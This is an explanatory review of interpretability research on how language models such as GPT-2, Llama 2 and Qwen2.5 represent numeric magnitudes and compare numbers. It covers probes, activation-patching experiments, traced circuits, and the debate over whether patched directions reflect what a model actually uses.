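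Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models compared numbers in the same notation without error, so they failed only when the notations were mixed. Some of that failure came from the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever its value.

The classifier could succeed even if the models had not already compared the numbers, because a linear classifier can subtract one log-magnitude from the other if the final activation holds both. Yuchi and colleagues argue that four of the models probably do make the comparison internally, because their classifiers remained accurate on close pairs for which a regression probe of log₂(a/b) did much worse. But part of that advantage could come from the difference in training, since a classifier only has to get the sign right, while a regression must also fit the size of every ratio.

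Timing may explain why information that a probe can recover does not help the model answer correctly. The most accurate probes came from later layers, perhaps too late for the model to use the information. Across the seven models, probe accuracy in the first three layers correlated strongly with answer accuracy, even though those probes were poor.

Yuchi and colleagues then added the classifier's error to the fine-tuning objective, so that training would improve the internal comparison as well as the answer. Average accuracy rose from 91.61% to 94.83%, although Llama 3.1's fell slightly. Better representations can evidently help a model learn the task. However, fine-tuning changes the model, and they acknowledge that they did not edit activations to see how the answers changed.

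### Editing Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui edited activations along straight directions in one of the early causal studies of numeric properties. They chose six properties from Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the activation at the end of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then trained a probe to predict the quantity the model stated, even if it was wrong.

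The probes were fitted with partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions one at a time. The first is the direction along which the activations covary most with the quantity. The method then removes what that direction explains and finds the next. The final prediction is a single weighted sum of the activations, so a probe with seven components amounts to one direction built in seven steps. Needing several components therefore does not by itself show that the quantity lies on a curve.

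In Llama 2 13B, R² was 0.91 for birth year with seven components, 0.43 for elevation, and at least 0.79 for every other property. Across the four models tested, two to six components generally gave 95% of the best score.

For the edits, they added a multiple of one PLS direction to the activations of 100 new entities, at up to four token positions and across five neighbouring layers. Asked for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, the unedited Llama 2 13B correctly answered 1902. Edits along two of the directions gave these answers:

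| Edit weight | First component | Fifth component |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a larger edit always gives a later year. The correlation was 0.91 for the first component, which covaried most with birth year, and 0.98 for the fifth, so the fifth controlled the answer more consistently.

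"Monotonic" here is a claim about order, so equal edits need not produce equal changes. In edits to the population of Zittau, a German town, the first step upward changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and larger steps produced 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The rank correlation was still 0.98. Some steps can also go the wrong way, as the answers 1815 and 1619 in the table show.

Their formal definition is stricter than their experiment. It requires the difference between any two entities' activations to be a multiple of the same vector, which would put all the entities on one line. Two people differ in much more than their birth years, so real activations cannot meet this condition. The edits test only whether moving an activation along a direction consistently makes the answer earlier or later.

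Across the 100 test entities, the average correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation responded strongly to edits despite having the worst probe, and longitude responded weakly despite having a good one, so a probe's score is a poor guide to how well its directions will work for editing. Longitude also wraps round at 180°, so no direction can keep its full order without a break.

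An edit along a "birth-year" direction can change the model's answer about birth year without acting on birth year alone. Birth-year edits also shifted the stated death year, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But in Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others, a small difference. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may have a general small-to-large direction, which it converts into a year or a population depending on the question. The gap was wider in the 13-billion-parameter model, which may also have more specific directions.

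### Changing the answer to a comparison

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024 preprint, published at a conference in 2025) examines questions that require comparing two values instead of stating one, such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" It covers birth years, death years and latitudes in Llama 3 8B, and birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using the instruction-tuned version of each model.

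El-Shangiti and colleagues began with 5,000 entities each for birth year, death year and latitude. They removed those whose values Llama could not state correctly and built 5,000 yes-or-no questions from the rest. With the best prompt, Llama answered about 75% of the birth- and death-year comparisons correctly but only 56% of the latitude comparisons. The researchers then fitted PLS probes with five components to activations at the end of each name. R² exceeded 0.8 for all three properties.

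El-Shangiti and colleagues left the first entity unchanged and added a multiple of the first PLS direction at the last token of the second. They then measured the share of answers that changed. In Llama, the PLS direction changed clearly more answers than a random direction for birth and death years, but the difference was smaller for latitude. The effect appeared in roughly the first half of the layers and then vanished. In Mistral, it peaked around layer 11 and disappeared by about layer 16. They plot these effects by layer but give no percentages in the text.

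If the question is whether A was born before B, moving B's birth year later should turn some answers from "no" to "yes" and none from "yes" to "no", but El-Shangiti and colleagues counted both changes as effects. A random direction is also an easy baseline to beat, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions its cosine with any particular direction is typically only about 1/64. A direction for an unrelated property would have been a harder test. They did not examine how much the results depended on the size of the edit.

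El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models first extract each entity's value from a linear subspace and then use these values to answer. The edits support a causal role for the subspace, at least for birth and death years. But they do not show how the models compare the two values, which would require tracing the attention heads and neurons that receive them. A general small-to-large direction could also produce the same changes in the answers.

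*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests more detailed hypotheses about the comparison. For 3 km and 500 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numbers differ by −2.22 and those of the units by 3. The sum, 0.78, is positive because 3 km is longer. A model could keep these two differences separate, or it could first convert each quantity to a common scale. Distributed alignment search on Qwen3-4B-Base gave higher interchange intervention accuracy for the separate differences in every layer reported. The common-scale hypothesis still did better than chance, so the evidence favours separate differences but does not rule out a common scale.

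### Straight edits in a curved space

These experiments show that straight directions carry the order of many quantities and that moving along them can change a model's answers. They do not show whether the curved remainder matters. On the semicircle of ages, 20 lies at (0.81, 0.59) and 50 at (0, 1). An edit along the first axis moves 20 to (0, 0.59), which matches 50 only in the first coordinate. If the model then treats the age as higher, the first coordinate can influence the answer, but the second may still affect how precisely the model distinguishes ages. Neither Heinzerling and Inui nor El-Shangiti and colleagues tested this, which would require changing only the remainder while holding the probe's prediction fixed.

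## How does a language model decide which number is larger?

El-Shangiti and colleagues changed a model's answer to a comparison by moving one value along a straight direction, but they did not trace the attention heads and neurons that compare the two values. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already traced such components for a simpler task, but could not show that the geometry of the numbers played a part. In September 2026, Hindupur and colleagues combined the two approaches. They traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares pairs of numbers, from straight directions in the middle layers to a signal that determines the answer.

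### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Hanna and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and recorded the probability it assigned to each two-digit ending. In this example, any ending above 32 makes sense. GPT-2 splits most of these years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so it completes the second year in a single step. The researchers scored each prediction as the total probability of the later years minus that of all the others. The score averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, which used 120 different nouns in place of "war".

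To find the components responsible, they used path patching, which gives a component the input it would have had in another run but lets the change reach the output only along a chosen path. In the other run, the start year ended in 01. A layer that normally raises the probability of years after 32 would instead raise the probability of years after 01, and the score would fall.

The search found seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of the last four layers. The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year and copy it forward. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then make the years after it more likely, and the MLP in layer 11 does this for roughly the first 50 of them. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs. When Hanna and colleagues supplied the real start year only through this circuit, and 01 everywhere else, the score was still 72.7%.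 When they did the reverse, it dropped to −36.6%, which means GPT-2 gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones.

No single neuron can make this comparison. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, so it changes the scores of the years in a fixed pattern, while the correct pattern depends on the start year. Several neurons with different patterns can produce the correct one together. The combined output of the ten most important of layer 10's 3,072 neurons roughly computed greater-than.

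Hanna and colleagues also tested whether these MLPs use the order of the years. When they plotted the first two principal components of the MLPs' inputs, the start years appeared in clockwise order. But removing these components hardly changed the score. They then removed everything a linear probe could use to recover the year from the heads' output, and the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. They wrote that GPT-2's structured number representations might matter for the task, but "our experiments struggle to prove this causally".

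The neurons could instead work like a lookup table, in which each start year triggers a memorized set of later years. Some of GPT-2's mistakes fit a narrow skill better than a general grasp of order. When the prompt gave the year an event ended and called for the year it started, GPT-2 used the same circuit and again predicted a later year. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) re-examined this circuit using transcoders, small networks that imitate an MLP layer while keeping few units active at a time. The transcoder units for layer 10 received information about two-digit numbers through head 1 of layer 9, one of the seven heads in the original circuit. This supports the route that Hanna and colleagues traced, but it is equally consistent with a lookup table and an ordered scale.

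### A patch that moves the winner

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen a prompt that asks for a single answer in a fixed format, gives the example "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Qwen answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers, so there are no errors to explain. Because Qwen produces one digit at a time, the experiments used pairs with different first digits, so that the first digit of the answer shows which number Qwen chose.

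Each patching experiment uses a set of three numbers, a > b > r, that are more than 10 apart. The clean prompt contains a and b, so the answer is a. The corrupted prompt replaces a with r, so the answer is b. Hindupur and colleagues ran every set twice, once with the changed number first and once with it second. They used 128 sets to find directions and rank neurons, and a separate 400 to evaluate the patches.

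In one case a is 99, b is 61 and r is 12. The patch copies the component along a direction u, at the position of the first number, from the clean run into the corrupted run:

| Run | Numbers in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99 and 61 | 99 |
| Corrupted | 12 and 61 | 61 |
| Corrupted, with the clean component along u | 12 and 61 | 12 |

The patched model wrongly answers 12. It would have answered 99 if the patch had carried that number through to the output, or 61 if the patch had done nothing. The answer 12 makes sense if the model first works out which position holds the larger number and then fetches the digits from that position. The patch made the first number count as large, so the model chose the first position, where the prompt still had 12.

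The component along u therefore influences which number the model selects, and the digits of the answer reach the output by a different route. Hindupur and colleagues studied only how the model finds the position of the selected number, not how it retrieves the digits.

This is also why they counted a patch as successful only if the model answered r. A patch that only copied the clean number into the corrupted run would raise the probability of a, which does not count. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by checking whether the first digit of r got the highest score in the whole vocabulary.

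IIA does not register a patch that moves the model towards r without changing its answer. For such cases, Hindupur and colleagues used a measure they call position recovery. Let D be the logit of r's first digit minus the logit of b's first digit. Then

position recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

Suppose D is −12 in the corrupted run, 0 in the clean run and −3 after the patch. Position recovery is then 9/12 = 0.75, but the patch counts as a failure for IIA because b still scores higher than r. The denominator averages 10 to 13 logits and only sets a rough scale. The clean prompt does not contain r, so a recovery of 1 has no special meaning, and some patches exceed it.

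### One direction for each number

Hindupur and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the direction u in the residual stream after layer 13, at the last digit of the first number. Copying the component along u changed the answer to r in 94.0% of the evaluation examples, while copying the entire activation at the same place did so in only 7.2%. In one of the failures, copying the component from a run on 52 and 33 into the corrupted prompt with 19 and 33 left the answer at 33.

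The activations at this place lie along a curve when plotted on their first and third principal components. Along u they keep their order. Hindupur and colleagues write the part of the activation that matters for the comparison as

u·f(y)

where y is the number and f is a function that need not be linear. They summarize its shape with a fitted curve of the form p log y + q. The direction is straight even though the numbers bunch up towards its upper end.

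Other work supports the roughly logarithmic spacing. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) projected hidden states onto a single line and reported that numbers are systematically spaced closer together as they get larger, similar to the logarithmic number line psychologists have proposed for humans. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that differences in log-magnitude explain 55–63% of the variance in the distances between number representations, compared with 8–15% for differences in the number of digits.

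For the second number, Hindupur and colleagues used a direction they call v₂, the first principal component of the layer-13 activations at the number's last digit. They avoided DAS because the direction it learned there partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the number. Patching along v₂ when the second number differed between the runs gave an IIA of 0.790. They found v₂ without using the model's answers, so its success is harder to attribute to a search for whatever changes the output.

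### Adding the two numbers in one place

At layer 13, the two magnitudes are still at different token positions, and a neuron can only use information at its own position. When only the first number differed between the runs, copying the entire layer-13 activation at the second number's position never produced the answer r, which shows that the first number's magnitude had not yet reached that position.

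Head 14 of layer 14 brings the first number over. At the last digit of the second number, it attends to the position of the first number whatever that number is, so it works as a copying head. In its output, DAS found a direction v₁ along which the first number's magnitude now lies. The residual connection adds the head's output to what was already there, and the relevant part of the activation becomes

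x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

The two functions may differ because one describes the first number after the head has transformed it and the other describes the second number in place.

A sum loses information if both terms point in the same direction. If the model stored the natural logarithms of 60 and 10 along a single direction, the total would be 4.09 + 2.30 ≈ 6.40 whichever number came first, and later layers could not recover the order from it. With perpendicular directions, the coordinates are (4.09, 2.30) in one order and (2.30, 4.09) in the other. In Qwen, the cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, an angle of about 95°, so each number barely affects the value read along the other's direction. The original direction u is more closely aligned with v₂ than v₁ is, so the head rotates the first number's representation away from the second's when copying it.

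Logarithmic spacing does not get in the way of the comparison. If f₁(y) = p₁ log y + q₁ and f₂(y) = p₂ log y + q₂, with p₁ and p₂ positive, then y₁ is larger than y₂ exactly when

f₁(y₁)/p₁ − f₂(y₂)/p₂ > q₁/p₁ − q₂/p₂

The left side is a weighted sum of the two coordinates and the right side is a constant, so the boundary between "first is larger" and "second is larger" is a straight line in the plane of v₁ and v₂, even if the two numbers have different scales. Hindupur and colleagues found such a boundary in the activations.

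They tested the plane by patching at the second number's position. The table gives the IIA for each edit, depending on which number differed between the runs:

| Component copied from the clean run | First number differed | Second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v₁, in the stream before layer 14's MLP | 0.710 | not tested |
| v₂, after layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
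| v₁ and v₂, as two separate edits | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, before layer 14's MLP | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| The entire activation after layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |

Patching just the two-dimensional plane worked almost as often as patching all 3,584 dimensions. The zeros show that each direction is specific to one number. Copying v₂ had no effect when only the first number had changed, and copying v₁ from the head had no effect when only the second number had changed.

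The results for v₁ also suggest that components other than head 14 supply some of the first number's magnitude. Editing the head's output changes only what that head contributes along v₁, while editing the stream before the MLP replaces everything along v₁, whatever its source. The stream edit raised IIA from 0.460 to 0.710. This is still well below the 0.940 for u, so part of the effect of u must reach the answer along other directions or at other positions.

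Hindupur and colleagues take the similar scores for the two separate edits and the plane edit as evidence that the model adds the two representations. The scores were close when the second number differed, but less close when the first did (0.675 and 0.810). The comparison is also not exact, because the separate edits act on the head's output and on layer 13, while the plane edit acts later. Moving the edit for v₁ to that later place was enough to improve its score.

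In another test, they set the two coordinates directly instead of copying them between prompts. They took the average coordinates for numbers near 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and wrote every combination into 64 prompts. The probability that the model chose the first number changed predictably across the plane, and its contour lines ran roughly parallel to the boundary between the two answers. This shows that position in the plane has a graded effect on the choice, which copying alone could not have shown.

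### From local comparisons to a single flag

A single weighted sum would be enough to separate the two answers in this plane. Qwen's MLP neurons do something more roundabout. They use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities:

activation = swish(g·x) × (h·x), where swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Both g and h are fixed weight vectors, so the neuron still receives its input through weighted sums. The first factor acts as a gate, which is close to zero when g·x is strongly negative. When g·x is strongly positive, the first factor is close to g·x, so the activation is roughly the product of two linear functions of x, which is quadratic.

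A hypothetical neuron shows how this produces a comparison that works only in one region, detecting the order of two large numbers but not of two small ones. Its gate input is 10(ln y₁ + ln y₂ − 8), and its other input is ln y₂ − ln y₁. For 60 and 80, the gate input is 4.8 and the activation is 1.36. Reversing the order changes the activation to −1.36. For 20 and 30, the gate input is −16, so the activation is practically zero in either order.

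The neurons that Hindupur and colleagues found in layer 14 behave similarly. Neuron 9459 signals which number is larger within a limited range, while neuron 6150 mainly responds when the inputs fall in a particular region. Layer 15 combines these signals. Over the whole range from 10 to 99, some of its neurons have positive activations when the second number is larger and negative activations when the first is larger.

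Hindupur and colleagues do not explain why the model compares in pieces. One possible reason is that the larger numbers are bunched together. If a single neuron measured only the difference between the two numbers' logarithms, its signal for 80 and 90 would be about a sixth of its signal for 10 and 20. Neurons that specialize in a region could amplify the small differences there.

The layer-15 neurons write their result along one direction of the residual stream, which serves as a flag with two values, one for each number that could be larger. A flag direction learned from cases where the first number differed had an IIA of 1.000 on new cases of the same kind, but only 0.655 on cases where the second number differed. This direction therefore does not capture everything that decides the answer in both kinds of cases.

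The neurons themselves came out of a search in two stages. First, Hindupur and colleagues patched the plane of v₁ and v₂ while holding the output of one later MLP at its value from the corrupted run. If the patch stops working, its effect must have passed through that MLP. This pointed to layers 14 and 15, which have 37,888 neurons between them. They then ranked these neurons by an estimate of how much each one passes on:

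(activation in the corrupted run − activation in the patched run) × slope

where the slope is the rate at which D changes with that neuron's activation. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did.

Freezing only these 12 neurons at their corrupted values significantly reduced the IIA of the patch in the plane. Random sets of 12 neurons served as a control. The result links the straight directions to identifiable parts of the network, but it does not show that the model would fail without these neurons.

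Hanna and colleagues had found a similar mechanism in GPT-2, where attention heads move a number to a later position and groups of MLP neurons share the comparison. GPT-2's MLPs directly make all the acceptable years more likely, while Qwen's produce a flag for a position. A lookup table could still describe the comparison step in GPT-2. It is less plausible for Qwen, because changing the position along two straight directions shifts the answer gradually, although neurons that each cover a small region do resemble a coarse table.

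The patching experiments used only numbers more than 10 apart, so they did not test close pairs such as 61 and 62, which Qwen also compares correctly. Hindupur and colleagues list failures that include several fairly close pairs, such as 89 and 71, although the list is only a selection. Yuchi and colleagues studied different models, using numbers in mixed notation. They compared the magnitudes predicted by a regression probe and found that accuracy fell to chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. A straight direction may therefore be enough for most pairs but too imprecise for the closest ones, where information from the curve or from individual digits could still help.

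### Three numbers and a running record

Hindupur and colleagues propose that, when a prompt contains three numbers, the model keeps a running record rather than comparing all three at the end. From the second number onwards, it sets a flag indicating whether each number is the largest so far.

| Numbers | Flag at the second | Flag at the third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 70, 50 | yes | no | second |
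| 20, 50, 70 | yes | yes | third |
| 70, 20, 50 | no | no | first |

The flags are enough to identify the largest number, which is the last one marked "yes", or the first number if none is marked "yes". A "no" means only that the largest number is not at that position.

At the second number, the model has seen only two numbers and uses the procedure described above. At the third, two heads of layer 14 bring in the earlier numbers. Head 14 copies the first and head 18 the second, and the activation becomes a sum of three terms:

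x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂) + v₃f₃(y₃)

Each fᵢ is nearly monotonic, so straight directions nearly preserve the order of all three numbers. Neurons in layer 14 again respond to limited regions, this time in a three-dimensional space, and a direction in layer 15 encodes the flag. At the last token of the prompt, head 27 of layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. The first two principal components of the residual stream after that layer indicate that position.

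The evidence for this version is weaker. Patches at a single position rarely changed the answer when the first or second number differed, so IIA was of little use and Hindupur and colleagues relied on position recovery. Position recovery shows that the logits moved in the expected direction, which is weaker evidence than a changed answer. The researchers also kept only sets of numbers that the model handled correctly in every order they used (1,341 out of 1,400), so the account describes only successful comparisons.

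By this measure, the flags at the second and third numbers affect the output, as do the two principal components in layer 20, whose position recovery matches that of the entire activation. But patching the second number's magnitude at the third number's position had very little effect. The model apparently decides whether the second number is largest in some other way, presumably starting from the flag at the second number. The third number's position also contains information about whether the first number is largest, although the simple rule in the table would not need it.

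The final step is mostly a hypothesis. Head 27 attends to the winner, but Hindupur and colleagues do not know how it selects the right position when two flags are both "yes", as with 20, 50, 70. They suggest the model may check the flags from last to first and stop at the first "yes". They also do not explain how the model turns the winning position into digits. They describe the procedure for lists of any length but traced it only for lists of three numbers. For longer lists, up to 20 numbers, they report accuracy but no comparable trace of the components.

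### One model and one operation

Hindupur and colleagues limit their claims to one model, to finding a maximum, and to concepts that can be placed on a number line and do not repeat. Most of the detailed results come from two-digit numbers, although they repeated the analysis of the individual number directions with three-digit numbers.

Comparisons in other models may work differently. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and looked for attention heads that bring the answer to the end of the prompt. In four Qwen models, a few heads accounted for much of the effect. The strongest in Qwen2.5-7B was head 15 of layer 18, and the activations at the last token separated "yes" from "no" only after that layer. This is consistent with a flag that forms at the second number in layer 15 and later moves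 to the last token, though neither study tested that connection.

In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the two answers were already separable before the layers with the strongest heads, and many heads had effects of similar size. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that models can be equally accurate without using the same mechanism. Their evidence on Llama and Gemma is limited because the effects were small and spread across many heads, so they could not trace the paths between heads. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar also found that Gemma 2 and Qwen3 differ in how they transform ordered quantities, including the magnitude of numbers.

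Adding units to the numbers changes the computation, even within the Qwen family. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports that patches worked best at the last token of the second quantity, where Hindupur and colleagues also found the comparison. But when two lengths were nearly equal, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, the exact ratio between them explained only 2% of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference, while two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. This is further evidence against a common scale, in addition to the results from distributed alignment search.

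Finding a maximum also depends only on the order of the numbers, so any straight direction that preserves that order is in principle enough, however unevenly it spaces them. Addition depends on the distances between numbers as well, and counting through the calendar requires December to lead back to January. Hindupur and colleagues explicitly say that such tasks may use more of the curve.

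## Does a successful patch along one direction prove that the model uses it?

A successful patch shows that changing a coordinate can change the answer, but that coordinate may not be what normally determines the answer. In the number-comparison study, for example, Hindupur and colleagues changed Qwen's choice in 94.0% of cases by copying only the component along the direction u, after layer 13, at the last digit of the first number. Copying the entire activation at that place, which includes the component along u, changed the choice in only 7.2% of cases.

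### When the part works better than the whole

In these experiments the clean prompt contains the numbers a and b, the corrupted prompt replaces a with a smaller number r, and a patch succeeds if the model answers r. The main scores count only the first digit of the answer. Hindupur and colleagues also let the model finish the number and scored the whole of it:

| Copied from the clean run | Number that differed | First digit correct | Whole number correct |
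|---|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | first | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Entire layer-13 activation, at the first number | first | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| v₂, at the second number | second | 0.790 | 0.785 |
| Entire layer-13 activation, at the second number | second | 0.980 | 0.115 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, at the second number | second | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, at the second number | first | 0.810 | 0.810 |
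| Entire layer-14 activation, at the second number | first | 0.825 | 0.825 |

The patches along straight directions score almost the same on both measures. Copying the entire layer-13 activation at the second number nearly always gives the right first digit but rarely the right number. The generated answers show why:

| Entire activation copied at | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
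| Second number | 55, 70 | 55, 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Second number | 71, 89 | 71, 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Second number | 56, 97 | 56, 27 | 27 | 27 |
| First number | 96, 46 | 20, 46 | 20 | 26 |
| First number | 60, 38 | 15, 38 | 15 | 12 |
| First number | 99, 61 | 12, 61 | 12 | 61 |

The answer 59 has the first digit of 52 and the last digit of 89. Hindupur and colleagues attribute the low whole-number score to such mixtures. The patch replaces the activation only at the number's last digit, so the model presumably still takes the first digit of r from its own position but takes the last digit of a from the patched position. The answer 27 counts as a success only because 97 and 27 end in the same digit. If the last digits were unrelated, they would match about one time in ten, which is close to the observed 11.5%.

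At the second number, then, the full patch selects the right position but corrupts the digit stored there, so its low whole-number score is not evidence against v₂.

This explanation does not cover the first number, where even the first digit is usually wrong. Hindupur and colleagues do not explain the 7.2%. The answers they list include a mixture (26), an unchanged answer (61) and a 12 that may come from the worked example in the prompt, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12". They chose the examples to include both successes and mistakes, so the list does not show how common each kind is.

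One inference is safe. Copying the entire activation is the same as copying the component along u and then copying everything else. Since u alone usually works and the combination usually fails, the rest of the activation must block or undo the effect of u. It could do so in at least two ways, both of which are conjectures:

- The rest may carry details of the clean number that disrupt the later retrieval of digits. The comparison would still depend on u.
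- The rest may contain a signal that normally offsets u. Suppose the evidence that the first number is larger is 3u − 2.5w, where u and w both go from 0 to 1 as the number grows. Copying u adds 3 to the evidence, but copying both adds only 0.5. The last digit's position would then contribute little in a normal run, and the magnitude would have to arrive mostly by another route, perhaps from the first digit's position.

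The second possibility would seriously weaken the claim that Qwen uses u, but it is less of a problem for the later part of the account, because the large discrepancy occurs only with u. Once layer 14 has brought the first number's magnitude to the second number's position, patching the plane of v₁ and v₂ has almost the same effect as patching the entire activation (0.810 and 0.825).

### How a patch can open a dormant path

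Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe how a direction can pass a patching test without carrying the signal in a normal run. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would change the output if its value changed.

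The network's hidden vector is (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when the input is 5. Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching either of the other units alone leaves the output at 1.

But we can also patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely, although the third unit still holds the old value. The runs differ along v because of the disconnected unit, but the patch also changes the dormant unit, giving it a value that the network never gives it.

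Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Their task uses a sentence that introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then mentions John again as he gives something away. The model has to name the recipient, Mary, whose name has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that the model does this mainly through attention heads. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write which of the two name positions to avoid, and later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

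The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction among that MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. They split each direction into a connected part, which later components can receive, and a disconnected part. The split is exact for the MLP because its output has only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect that output. For the residual stream, they approximated the split using the inputs to three of the later heads.

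The score below is the average percentage by which a patch reduces the model's logit preference for the correct name. When the score is above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

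Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminates most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests such directions need not reflect anything the MLP learned. The residual-stream direction remains effective under the same removal test. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

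They also considered that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch moves only one of them. They thought this less likely, partly because it would have to happen in many layers. They recommend searching for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking each one against more than the final output.

Qwen's u is in the residual stream, so it avoids the exact problem found in the MLP. This is only a partial safeguard, because all later computation at one token position has to go through the residual stream there, but a two-digit number occupies two positions, and information about its size could bypass the one that holds u. The patching results also resemble the warning sign in the MLP column, where patching one direction has a large effect and patching the entire activation has almost none.

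### Is "illusion" the right word?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected Makelov's interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same split to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is a good direction. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction would count as an illusion too.

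The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its own length of 0.45. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling to that length gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss rather than increasing it, contrary to a footnote in the reply. The test still fails in the toy network, because the misleading direction has the same connected part after rescaling and also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the good one. The test cannot separate the two directions in a network with a single output, but it can be more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

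Wu and colleagues also argue, independently of this calculation, that a faithful representation will often have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in some directions that later components ignore. They therefore regard the supposed illusions as facts about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues had partly conceded this point by noting that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. But they argue that real networks are different because attention heads and MLP layers do different jobs, so a rotation that mixes them would make little sense.

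Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They argue that the logit score can exaggerate small effects. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the score, arguing that several components usually share a task, so three that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer.

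In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction trained this way only has to produce one known answer and may not work for anything else.

Both groups nevertheless place the signal in the same part of GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP. The groups disagree mainly about how to interpret a direction that works in a component with little overall effect, a question that also applies to u.

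### Checks on the learned directions

A DAS direction in Qwen has 3,584 adjustable entries, so it can easily fit a small set of examples. With 16 fitting examples, Hindupur and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but only 0.688 on new ones. They therefore used 128 fitting examples, and all their reported scores come from examples outside that set.

They also trained u again from a different random start. For two-digit numbers, the cosine between the two versions was 0.99 (an angle of about 8°), and both had an IIA of 0.94. For three-digit numbers, the cosine was 0.82 (about 35°), and the IIAs were 0.86 and 0.80. They trained the other learned directions only once.

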